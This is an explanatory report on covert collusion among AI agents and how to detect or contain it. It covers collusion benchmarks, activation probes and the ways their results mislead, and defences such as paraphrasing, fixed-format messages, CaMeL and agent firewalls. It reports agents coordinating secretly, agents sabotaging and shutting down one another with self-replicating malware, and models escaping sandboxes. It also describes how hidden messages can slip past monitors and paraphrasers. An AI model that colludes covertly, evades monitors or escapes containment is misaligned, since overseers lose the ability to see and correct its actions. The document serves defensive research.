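Many failures between agents involve no attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe heating and cooling controllers that keep reacting to each other, so a building switches back and forth between heating and cooling and wastes energy. They cite simulations in which poor coordination between controllers accounted for 25–45% of energy waste and faults in smart buildings and industrial systems.

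They also describe a small experiment from Hammond's report, in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles before the rewriting and fewer than 60% after eight rewrites, even though no agent lied or gained anything from the errors.

The Oxford team allows for such cases through its "source of intent" attribute and its "directness" dimension. But if every harmful interaction counts as a security problem, calling it one no longer helps anyone choose a remedy. An engineer who staggers the controllers' reaction times may fix the building permanently, because ordinary controllers don't search for a way round the fix as a fraudster would. Security methods are mainly worth using when a person, an agent or a training process adapts to the defence. By that test, a hidden code that training has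 rewarded is a security problem even if no one intended it, while the garbled news articles need ordinary quality control.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that a system for assigning blame may accuse harmless agents when a design flaw caused the problem, and so leave the flaw unfixed.

A threat model also has to specify whose interests need protecting, which is difficult when agents have different owners. The Oxford team concedes that it may be unclear which agents are "insiders" and which are "outsiders". In a marketplace, a seller's agent needs protection from fraud, but buyers may need protection from that same agent. The usual assumption that only a limited number of parties are compromised doesn't help here. If all the sellers keep prices high because it is profitable, none of them has been compromised, and there is no honest majority to outvote them.

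### How much cooperation does suspicion cost?

If agents treated every partner as a possible traitor, they would lose much of the benefit of working together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that constant suspicion of teammates "would destroy trust in cooperation". Ko and colleagues call cooperation "constructive collusion" and warn that a strict ban on all collusion could also prohibit useful teamwork.

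A simple calculation shows when suspicion pays. Suppose an agent gains 10 from sharing its work with an honest partner and loses 100 if the partner is compromised. If the probability of a compromised partner is q, the agent gains on average

10(1 − q) − 100q,

which is positive as long as q is below about 9%. With q at 1%, sharing is worth 8.9 each time, and an agent that always assumed the worst would give this up. But if the possible loss were 10,000, sharing would cost the agent about 90 on average, even though 99% of its partners were honest.

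Worst-case reasoning makes most sense when the possible loss is huge or irreversible, and less sense for everyday work where mistakes are easy to correct. This is a good reason to take reversibility seriously and to vary the level of suspicion across a system.

Suspicion also interferes less with cooperation when it is directed at a specific kind of message. The Oxford analysis describes an experiment by Peigné et al. (2025) in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, where a malicious instruction could spread and cause an explosion. The researchers gave the agents a false memory of refusing such an instruction and warning their colleagues about it. The laboratory then avoided an explosion 90.0% of the time, up from 76.7%. The agents accepted unusual but harmless requests about as often as before, 87.6% of the time compared with 87.1%.

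### Could the taxonomy be wrong?

A list of possible threats is hard to refute. A kind of attack that hasn't occurred may still occur, and its authors can add a category for anything unexpected. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues called their first table of threats "incomplete", which was honest but meant that no omission could count against it.

For the same reason, a successful prediction from a long list is weaker evidence than it looks. Anderson counts three of the Oxford team's warnings as fulfilled. If each of the ten categories had an independent 30% chance of producing a real incident in the same period, at least one would do so 97% of the time, and three or more 62% of the time. To claim foresight, the team would need to have said in advance which incidents were most likely, or which would not happen.

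A taxonomy is mainly a tool for finding problems, so a better test is whether people who use it find faults that others miss. Some of the Oxford team's narrower claims are easier to check than the list as a whole. For example, the claim that testing agents separately isn't enough would look weak if such tests reliably predicted how groups of agents behaved.

### Does a focus on collusion hide other failures?

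Anderson accepts that collusion is a serious danger but warns against treating it as the only one. Different ways of training agents to work in groups can lead to different failures:

- Agents trained only to cooperate may defer too readily to a group and abandon their own tasks, which makes large-scale collusion easier.
- Agents rewarded for their individual contributions to a shared task may claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it.
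- Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others and seek power over them.

Fixing one failure can make another worse. Developers want an agent to stick to its assigned goal so that a group can't recruit it. But an agent that sticks to its goal too firmly may resist correction from people or fight any agent that gets in its way.

In an experiment that Anderson describes, Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same software and gave them slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down one another, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

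Conflict can also arise when agents have better options. The Oxford analysis cites Rivera et al. (2024), who had language models run eight simulated countries. All five models they tested escalated in some way, even when the scenario started out neutral and peaceful choices were available.

In both experiments, the agents caused serious real or simulated damage by failing to cooperate. If a developer responded to the July incident only by training agents to distrust one another, that might make another secret message board less likely but this kind of fight more likely.

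## Can hidden coordination be detected?

Researchers have detected hidden coordination in laboratory tests, in some cases almost perfectly. But no published detector is yet accurate enough to pick out a few colluding agents among very many honest ones. Defenders can look at four kinds of evidence, and each requires a different kind of access.

| Evidence | What the defender has to see | Who can usually see it |
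|---|---|---|
| Text | The messages the agents exchange | Whoever runs the channel |
| Behaviour over time | Messages, tool use and timing over many runs | Whoever keeps the logs |
| Consequences | What each agent did and how well it fared | Whoever runs the market or sets the task |
| Internal activity | The numbers each model computes as it writes | Whoever runs the models |

A company that runs all its own agents can gather all four. A marketplace whose traders belong to different firms can't look inside the traders' models and may see only some of their messages.

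### What can an AI reader find in the text?

The simplest monitor is a language model that reads the agents' messages. If the agents disguise their hidden messages perfectly, the monitor can only guess whether any are there. Even when the disguise is imperfect, the monitor usually lacks the key or shared history that the receiver uses to find them.

Motwani and colleagues proved that detection would be possible in principle if the overseer could list what an agent knows. The list would expose even perfectly disguised coordination, because it would include the agents' shared key and any private code.

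Nobody can make a complete list of what an agent knows. A language model stores its knowledge in billions of numbers, and researchers can recover only fragments of it. The list would also grow with every document the agent read and every message it received. Two agents that developed a convention by trial and error might never have written it down.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* shows how AI readers perform in practice. The paper introduces NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for testing collusion detectors. In one task, four agents chat while playing blackjack. The odds shift as cards leave the deck, so in the collusive games one agent tracks the cards and signals the odds to a partner through the chat, and the partner bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code in private before play begins. The task includes 20 collusive games and 20 honest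 ones.

| Reader | What the researchers gave it | Collusive games caught (of 20) | Honest games wrongly flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No specific guidance | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the cheating | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples of collusion in committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No specific guidance | 20 | 20 |
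| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the cheating | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

Without guidance, Claude caught every cheat, but only because it flagged every game. Given a description and examples of the collusion, it made no mistakes, even though the examples used different codes from the games. The colluders' messages must therefore have left some trace in the text, so the game doesn't test whether perfectly disguised collusion can be detected. It does show how much detection depends on knowing what to look for, since Claude missed nearly half the cheats when it had seen only another kind of collusion.

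### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model writes, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. To build one, the NARCBench researchers recorded the activations of colluding and honest agents and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separated the two groups. If z is the list of an agent's activations and d is the list of weights, the agent's score is

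s = z · d = Σ zᵢdᵢ.

A higher score means that the agent's internal activity looks more like a colluder's.

Because collusion involves a group, the researchers tried five ways of combining evidence from all the agents. The simplest takes the highest score. Another takes the gap between the average of the two highest scores and the average of the two lowest. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The highest score is 2.1, and the gap is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. If all four scored about 2, perhaps because they were honestly discussing a fraud, the highest score would hardly change but the gap would almost vanish. It would also vanish if all four were colluding.

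The other three methods use more of the data. One combines several features of the scores, such as their average and spread. Another feeds all the agents' activations into an additional classifier. The last measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores. The researchers know of no test that is best in every case. Taking the highest score works well when one agent stands out sharply, while averaging the scores works better when several agents each differ slightly from normal.

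The researchers trained the probes on simulated committees. They wrote 50 scenarios in 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee has to decide which of two patients gets a liver. In each scenario, four agents discuss the case and vote. In the collusive version, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers kept only the 36 of 50 collusive runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and visibly coordinated.

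They then tested the probes, without further training, on the card game and on six other kinds of collusion:

- slipping a security flaw past code reviewers
- promoting a stock
- sabotaging a software release
- biasing a knowledge base
- slanting a research report
- slanting a news story

They did this for four models that anyone can download. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one.

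| Model | Card game: best method | Card game: worst method | Other tasks: best method | Other tasks: worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The best method scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the card game for every model, without any examples of card counting. Claude scored much lower after seeing the same kind of training material. In principle, a probe could detect even a perfectly disguised message, because it doesn't depend on flaws in the text.

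But the best method differed between models. A method that compares the similarity of activations scored 0.99 on the card game with gpt-oss-20b but only 0.76 with DeepSeek. With Qwen3, it was perfect on the card game but no better than guessing on the other tasks. A defender has to choose a method before knowing which kind of collusion will occur, so the "best method" column overstates the performance a defender could count on.

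A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold a defender would use. On the other tasks with Llama, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones. On the card game, one method caught every collusive game at that threshold, but 20 honest games are far too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector that raises no false alarms in 20 games could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

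The threshold may not stay valid. Das and colleagues (2026) told colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The AUROC barely changed, but a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer of them. If every colluder's score falls by the same amount, the colluders may still rank above the honest agents but drop below the threshold.

Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3 agents, it remained easy to detect in the card game, but the methods scored between 0.42 and 0.74 on the other tasks.

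### Do probes detect collusion or an instruction to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent meant to follow it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction along with a note saying they had decided to refuse.

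The NARCBench probe couldn't tell colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. They then trained a new probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the note from what the agents could see, the new probe's AUROC fell to 0.61.

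They found a second flaw in the usual tests: the tests score each run after the committee has voted. At that point, a rule that only checks who voted for the colluders' option scores 0.990 without looking inside any model, but the rule detects nothing before the vote.

This evidence changes how we should read the NARCBench results. Detecting a planted instruction is useful if an attacker has slipped it into a document that an agent reads, but an operator can often search its own agents' inputs for such instructions. Collusion that develops in training or through repeated interaction, with no instruction to find, is more worrying.

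Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 even after they removed the instruction, so the models' activity seems to contain some information about the decision. The probe was a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the models instead of stating it in an instruction. Probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have detected some other effect of the training.

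Text readers did poorly here partly because the public discussion often contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Even a reader given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Differences between the results of probes and text readers therefore partly reflect that probes had evidence the readers lacked.

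*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* also tested agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, the researchers judged that at least one agent had colluded, for instance by approving work it couldn't verify. Only two of those 229 rounds contained any written sign of coordination. Of the five probe methods, the best scored 0.73 and three did no better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement. If so, the labels overstate how much collusion there was, which partly explains the low scores.

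### Can an agent's actions give it away?

A hidden message matters only if it changes what somebody does, so it can show up in behavior. Real casinos can catch card counters by watching their bets, and the bets in the NARCBench game provide the same evidence. The bets of the partner who received the signals correlated with the card count at +0.42 on average, while the other players' bets showed almost no correlation. Anyone who can see the cards and the bets can calculate this without access to the models. But each game had only eight hands, and the correlation in single games ranged from −0.88 to +0.95, so one game would rarely have been enough to accuse anyone.

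Anwar and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general measure by comparing how much a message helps its receiver with how much it helps a reader who can't decode what it hides. In the GPT-5.6 Sol games from *Despite Instructions*, for example, the receiver that had learned the code was right about 73 percentage points more often than a copy without that history, far more than the summaries' visible content could explain.

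The overseer can use this measure without knowing what innocent text looks like, which was one of the most demanding assumptions in Cachin's theory. The overseer does need to know what the receiver was trying to achieve and to have a comparable agent that lacks only the code. Shared background can also be innocent. A colleague who has worked on a project for a year gets more from a short note than a newcomer does, so the overseer can't tell from a large gap alone whether the extra information was forbidden.

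### Who gained from the outcome?

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, looked for collusion in how a team shared out its rewards. They gave agents joint tasks, such as dividing up software jobs or scheduling patients, for which a formula scores every possible outcome. An agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by making its best choice while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is

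average regret of the outsiders − average regret of the suspected colluders.

If each outsider could have gained 5 points by choosing differently and each suspect only 2, the advantage is 3. A high value means the suspects got closer to their best possible outcome than the outsiders did.

The main experiment covered 19 models. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents in each team a private channel, without suggesting that they use it to collude, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. The researchers describe this as evidence that most models have a propensity to collude, but if the channel had no effect, at least 11 of 19 would rise by chance about a third of the time. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero.

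The agents' messages changed more clearly. An AI judge rated them for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). The judge agreed with people's ratings about as well as people agreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues call plotting without matching action "collusion on paper". Some of this apparent plotting may have been ordinary planning. In one example from a private channel, an agent only suggests that the pair avoid doing the same work. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

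The results were clearer when the researchers told agents to pursue a hidden aim. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent in charge of supplies. When these coalitions secretly favoured themselves, the hospital performed about as well as one with honest agents, but the colluders usually did better than the other agents. An overseer who watched only the hospital's total score would have missed this. Comparing the members' gains with those of the other agents can reveal such a coalition, and reading the messages can catch plots that fail.

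This kind of audit is best suited to pre-release tests, because the auditor has to know the team's intended objective and which agents might be colluding. A team of six has 15 pairs. If an auditor tested every pair, and each test had an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, an honest team would trigger at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. A team of 100 has 4,950 pairs, so false alarms would be almost certain without a much stricter threshold.

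### What can an outsider learn from logs?

The operator of a shared marketplace often has neither a formula for the best outcome nor access to the models. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a detector for this situation. It uses only the messages, tool calls and timing that the operator can observe, and it combines five signals:

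- whether one agent's output predicts outcomes, such as who wins an auction, over many runs
- whether that link weakens when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities
- whether the wording differs from normal wording in the same context
- whether messages or actions have unusual timing
- whether agents call their tools in unusual patterns

The first signal can reveal collusion that a message-by-message check would miss. Suppose two agents use "Hi" and "Hello" as a code, and write each equally often, just as innocent agents do. If the receiver's yes-or-no decisions match the greetings 20 times in a row, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in a million. If the agents also encrypted their code with a shared key, even this link would disappear, and someone would have to notice that the receiver knew things it should not have known.

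Ghanem proposes using honest runs to set the alarm threshold, so that the detector wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of them, and then testing the detector on simulated procurement auctions, peer review and code review. How well it works is still unknown, because Ghanem labels every figure in the results tables an illustrative placeholder.

The mathematical part holds. Ghanem extends the earlier limit on detection, √(D/2), to overseers who see only some of the messages. If the messages are independent and the overseer sees a quarter of them, D falls to a quarter of its value and the limit is halved. For example, if an overseer's hit rate could exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points with a complete log, it could exceed it by at most 5 with the partial log.

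Longer observation should help detect imperfect schemes, but researchers have hardly tested this. Chu found no benchmark in the surveyed research for attacks that build up over several sessions.

### Why would most alarms be false?

Collusion may be rare, and if it is, most of the alarms from even a very good detector can be false. Suppose an operator checks a million runs, of which 100 involve collusion. A detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 runs, which is 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,098 alarms are genuine.

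| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Collusive runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1% | 38 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

The first row uses the 38% hit rate that NARCBench's best method achieved with Llama on tasks other than the card game. Raising this to 99% would help much less than reducing the false alarms. But a very low false-alarm rate is hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that it is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 honest runs with no false alarms. NARCBench has a few dozen honest runs per task. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark is much larger, with 2,500 committee runs and 1,476 code-review runs of all kinds, but it is still too small for this.

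Repeated checks create more false alarms. If a daily check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest group, the group has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The NARCBench paper suggests a remedy that works like a bet. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each check by a number that reflects the new evidence. It chooses these numbers so that, if the group is honest, they average no more than 1 whatever has happened before. Ville's inequality then guarantees that, for an honest group, the probability of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 100, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the checks continue.

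However, the monitor usually needs more evidence to catch real colluders than a single test of fixed length would. The guarantee also fails if the monitor is wrong about how honest agents behave. The NARCBench researchers have not yet tested the method at scale. Mohsin and Rahman built a live alarm with a different statistical guarantee and found that rewording the agents' instructions was enough to break it, though they describe a way to restore it.

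### What is an imperfect detector good for?

It can still narrow the search. In the example, an operator who investigates the 10,098 flagged runs instead of all one million will find 99 of the 100 collusive ones. But flagged runs are hard to investigate. A bank that flags a suspicious payment can phone the customer, while someone who reads a flagged conversation between agents may see only innocent text.

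A better second check would be an experiment in which the operator reruns the receiving agent with a different but equally reasonable message to see whether its decision changes, as the researchers did in the Sol games. This would take too much compute to do for every run, but perhaps not for 1% of them. Because the experiment provides a different kind of evidence from the first alarm, the two checks are less likely to produce the same error.

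The same detector's alarms are much more reliable where collusion is common. Suppose data has leaked from a group of agents, and an investigator estimates that 100 of their 1,000 runs involved collusion. The detector would catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so about 92% of its alarms would be correct. Collusion can be similarly common in tests before release, because testers can choose situations in which agents benefit from colluding.

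A detector can also reveal widespread collusion without reliably identifying which runs are collusive. In a million honest runs, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, usually give or take 200. If 1,000 of the runs were collusive, it would raise about 980 more, too many to explain by chance. A developer could therefore learn that a new model colludes more than the old one, even though nine in ten alarms would be false. With only 100 collusive runs, the extra 98 alarms would fall within the normal variation. The method also requires the false-alarm rate to be the same for both models, which is hard to guarantee when the probe has to be retrained for each one.

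Developers may also want to use a detector in training, by penalising the runs it flags. In the earlier example, secrecy stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded one half, so a 99% hit rate would be more than enough to discourage it, but a 38% hit rate would not. But training can also teach agents to evade the detector, so developers need a second detector, kept out of training, to tell whether the agents have stopped colluding or have only become harder to catch.

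## Can harm be limited when the coordination goes undetected?

Harm can often be limited even when coordination goes undetected, because a system can restrict what agents are able to do. Banks protect cash cards this way. A cash machine can't distinguish a thief who knows the PIN from the card's owner, but a €500 daily withdrawal limit caps how much the thief can take each day.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to groups of agents. If some coordination looks exactly like honest behaviour, no monitor can detect it, so security has to limit what the coordination could achieve. They propose environment-level guarantees, which are constraints on agents' permissions, resources, shared memory and ways of interacting that bound the worst possible harm even if nobody identifies an attack. These would be used alongside monitoring. Their April 2026 analysis leaves the formal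 theory to later work, so the term "guarantee" is ambitious for now.

A limit also has to cover the group. If 40 agents can each spend €500 a day and all of them collude, the worst case is €20,000 a day.

### Permissions, networks and shared memory

The oldest of these constraints is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. It protects secrets better than any inspection of messages, because an agent that never receives a diagnosis can't leak it, however well it can hide information. But according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most companies let agents log in with an account belonging to a person or an existing service. The agent then inherits access it doesn't need, and investigators can't tell from the records whether the agent or the person acted. Permissions set separately for each tool also fail to block dangerous combinations, like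 reading customer records and then emailing outsiders. A permission system that judges whole sequences of actions is still a research problem.

Separating networks limits which agents can contact each other. Twelve agents that can all contact one another form 66 pairs that might collude, but if they are divided into three isolated groups of four, they form only 18. An operator can also cut connections during risky operations or after unusual activity. Stricter designs make every agent prove its identity and get authorisation for each request, but the Oxford team concedes that this doesn't stop steganography. Colluding agents usually have permission to talk to each other. Emergency "kill switches" can be used only after somebody notices the attack.

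Shared memory needs the same care as a network connection because agents can use it to pass messages. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) recommends treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with controls on who can use it and checks on what goes in and comes out. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 built their message board in a service where each could see traces of the others. Giving each agent a private view of the service would have closed that route without anyone having to read the messages, though the agents might have found another.

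How much these measures achieve depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Limit that works without detection | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents copy a large database | A cap on how much they can read and send | Small extracts |
| Agents leak one yes-or-no fact | Keeping the fact from any agent that talks to outsiders | Agents that need the fact for their work |
| Agents steal money | A spending limit for the whole group | Losses up to the limit |
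| Agents flood a website | A cap on total requests | Slower service for honest visitors |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Little, short of a cap on prices | Most of the harm |

The last row is the weakest because a seller's agent has to be able to set prices, and no permission can allow honest prices while blocking collusive ones.

Every limit also depends on the software that enforces it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Researchers found two flaws in Anthropic's own MCP file-handling program that let an agent break out of its confined environment. Some models have also escaped from weak sandboxes in tests, so an operator can't assume that a sandbox will contain an agent.

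### What does rewriting the messages achieve?

An overseer can paraphrase everything the agents write to destroy hidden messages that depend on exact wording, but the agents could still hide messages in their choice of what to say.

Motwani and colleagues proved a limit on how much information agents can hide in messages that pass through an ideal paraphraser, which removes every trace of the original wording and preserves the meaning exactly. The hidden channel can carry at most the entropy of the meaning, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of what to say is. For example, if an agent reports that it has finished three jobs and could plausibly have done them in any order, there are six possible orders, so the order alone could hide up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The paraphraser has to preserve the order because it is part of the meaning.

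The theorem gives only an upper bound and doesn't prove that agents could use all of that entropy. The bound would be zero if agents had no choice about content, but such agents would be of little use in most joint tasks.

Changing the meaning of messages as well as their wording would close more of the channel, but the overseer would then need to understand the task as fully as the agents do. If the order of jobs depended on when customers phoned, an overseer that couldn't see the calls couldn't tell whether the order reflected them or a secret. Changing the order might leave the agents with conflicting records of what had happened. Rewording can also fail, as Motwani and colleagues cite work by Baranchuk showing that error correction can protect perfectly secure messages against simple paraphrasing.

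Paraphrasing agents' messages can have severe drawbacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test with ChatDev, a system in which language-model agents develop software together. The agents tried to make five games, ten times each, under three conditions, including simple paraphrasing, which ignored a message's context, and context-aware paraphrasing, which took it into account.

| Paraphrasing | Runs that passed | Partial successes | Failures |
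|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Simple | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Context-aware | 3 | 14 | 33 |

A drop from 15 passes to 4 would happen by chance in only about one in a hundred such tests. Seven of the eleven lost passes came from one game, Painter, but failures rose in four of the five games under either kind of paraphrasing. Context-aware paraphrasing did no better than simple paraphrasing, and the Oxford team reports that some hidden channels survived.

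Software is probably a hard case, since changing one name or requirement can break a program. Agents that exchange routine offers might lose much less, but their designer would do better to stop using free text.

### Can developers train the behaviour away?

Motwani and colleagues argue that developers generally can't limit the harm from undetected coordination if the agents' common knowledge is very large or unknown to the developer, and the developer trains the agents by black-box optimisation. This kind of training adjusts a model according to its outputs without examining how the model produced them.

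Let S be the secret, U the agent's messages and K whatever the two agents both know. The mutual information I(U; S) measures how many bits the messages reveal about the secret to someone without K. An obvious way to train the agent is to penalise it until this falls to zero. But if the secret is independent of K, then

I(U; S) ≤ I(U; S | K),

where the right-hand side is what the messages reveal to someone who does know K. The left-hand side can be zero while the right-hand side is large. Suppose "Hi" means yes or no according to a random key that only the two agents have. The developer finds that "Hi" follows a yes exactly as often as a no, so the greeting seems to reveal nothing. The receiver learns one bit from every post.

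The developer should therefore penalise the right-hand side, but can't calculate it without the key. Even a 100-bit key has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to try. Knowing all of K may not be enough either, because K might include the receiver's public key. The sender could then hide messages that only the holder of the matching private key can read.

This argument is persuasive for agents that already share a good key, but much weaker as a claim about training in general. The proof is a short sketch concluding that the problem "may be intractable", and it doesn't show that every training method fails. A developer who trains its own agents also has considerable control over K. It can pair an agent with new partners and erase their memories between rounds, so that private conventions have little chance to develop. Motwani and colleagues themselves mention off-belief learning, a training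 method that can suppress such conventions among cooperating agents, but only in its most basic form.

The theorem also does not cover incentives. The penalties reduced market division between pricing agents by making it less profitable, without anyone having to decode the agents' messages.

Developers could instead try to remove what agents need to hide messages. They could filter texts about steganography out of the training data, but this could also remove useful knowledge, and a capable model might work out the techniques anyway. They could also restrict agents to an approved list of tools. This matters more now that agents can build covert channels with ordinary tools. Removing sources of randomness would achieve little, since Motwani and colleagues proved that a model can generate random-looking choices by itself as long as its inputs are sufficiently unique.

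### Forms instead of free text

An agent can hide far less information in a form with fixed fields than in a paragraph. Two existing defences use this kind of structure, though their designers had other threats in mind.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, studied an AI assistant that plans a trip by negotiating with an outside AI travel agent. The outside agent may try to extract private data or persuade the assistant to do things the user doesn't want. The original design had three barriers. The first converted incoming messages into a fixed format, the second cut the user's data down to what the task needed, and the third checked the assistant's planned actions against rules learned from simulations. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and the success rate of a trick that got the assistant to delete calendar entries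 fell from 45% to zero.

A revised design used two barriers and faced a harder test of 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate fell from about 85% to 10% for attacks on privacy, and from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions. The assistants' plans were usually as good as before or better, in contrast to the ChatDev result. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this was because the assistants had less irrelevant material to distract them.

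In this design, a language model translates each incoming message into fields such as price and number of bedrooms. An ordinary program then rejects any field or value that isn't on an approved list and replaces names with labels. A hotel whose name contained an instruction would reach the assistant as "hotel_3". The other barrier stands between the assistant and the user's records, and might replace a full address with "London region". This barrier never receives the outsider's messages, so the outsider can't use them to manipulate it.

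Both barriers are designed for cases where the user's assistant is honest. If it were secretly working with the outsider, the barrier around the records would still help, because the assistant couldn't leak an address it had never received. The message format would help less, since it restricts only incoming messages. An operator worried about collusion would have to convert outgoing messages to that format too.

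Even then, the form would reduce hidden communication but not end it. A price between €100.00 and €199.99 has 10,000 possible values, enough to hide up to 13 bits. If the form accepts only multiples of €10, ten values remain, which can hide about 3.3 bits at most. Stealing a database would then take much longer, but an agent could still leak a diagnosis. Abdelnabi and colleagues also expect fixed formats to suit predictable business such as travel and insurance much better than programming or open-ended collaboration, where more fields would need free text.

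The other defence is CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti et al. (2025) that the Oxford team presents as a model of security by design. It protects agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. A conventional program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action. If a document contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger, the model that reads it can't send anything, and the rules block the transfer. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, with little change in the number of tasks completed.

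Tracking the origin of data could be powerful against collusion because it doesn't require detecting a hidden code. If the program labelled everything derived from a medical record as confidential, it could block all of it from reaching an outside agent, even if the text looked innocent. But it would also block harmless messages that drew on the record, and some jobs consist of sending such messages. CaMeL also relies on the model that writes the plan, so it offers little protection if that model is colluding.

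CaMeL is also poorly suited to conversations between agents. It works best when the plan doesn't depend on what the agent reads along the way, but in a negotiation nearly every step does. Abdelnabi and colleagues designed their barriers for this situation, in which they consider a predefined list of permitted actions either inadequate or too restrictive.

### Should every agent have a cryptographic identity?

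After an incident, investigators need to know which agent did what, and cryptographic identities would help. Each agent would sign its messages with a private key, and anyone could check the signatures with the matching public key. An agent then couldn't easily deny what it sent or impersonate another. Several proposals for governing agents call for a public registry of these public keys, including one co-written by Krawiecka, a leading author of the Oxford analysis.

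The same keys could help agents collude. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that a public-key registry lets two agents who have never met covertly agree on a secret. The agents can also authenticate their hidden messages, so an overseer could not expose them by planting a fake one.

Giving agents identities can help them collude, but withholding identities would greatly hinder investigators and might barely inconvenience colluders. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's scheme lets agents establish a secret covertly without any registry, and agents with ordinary tools can generate their own keys. In July 2026, at least 19 of the OpenAI agents adopted signatures on their own initiative.

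A platform could also reduce the risk by holding the agents' private keys and signing messages for them. The agents would still be identifiable, but they couldn't use those keys to read or authenticate anything hidden. However, everyone would have to trust the platform.

### Who answers for harm that several agents cause together?

A signature proves who sent a message, but that is often not enough to establish who caused the harm. One natural test is whether the harm would have happened without a given agent. Suppose agents from two companies together cause a €1 million loss that neither could have caused alone. Removing either agent would have prevented the loss, so under this test each is fully responsible. If either agent could have caused the whole loss alone, removing just one would not have prevented it, so under the same test neither is responsible.

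The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. It assigns €500,000 to each agent in both cases. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that such methods assume agents are cooperative and have known objectives, and that malicious agents can disguise what they contributed.

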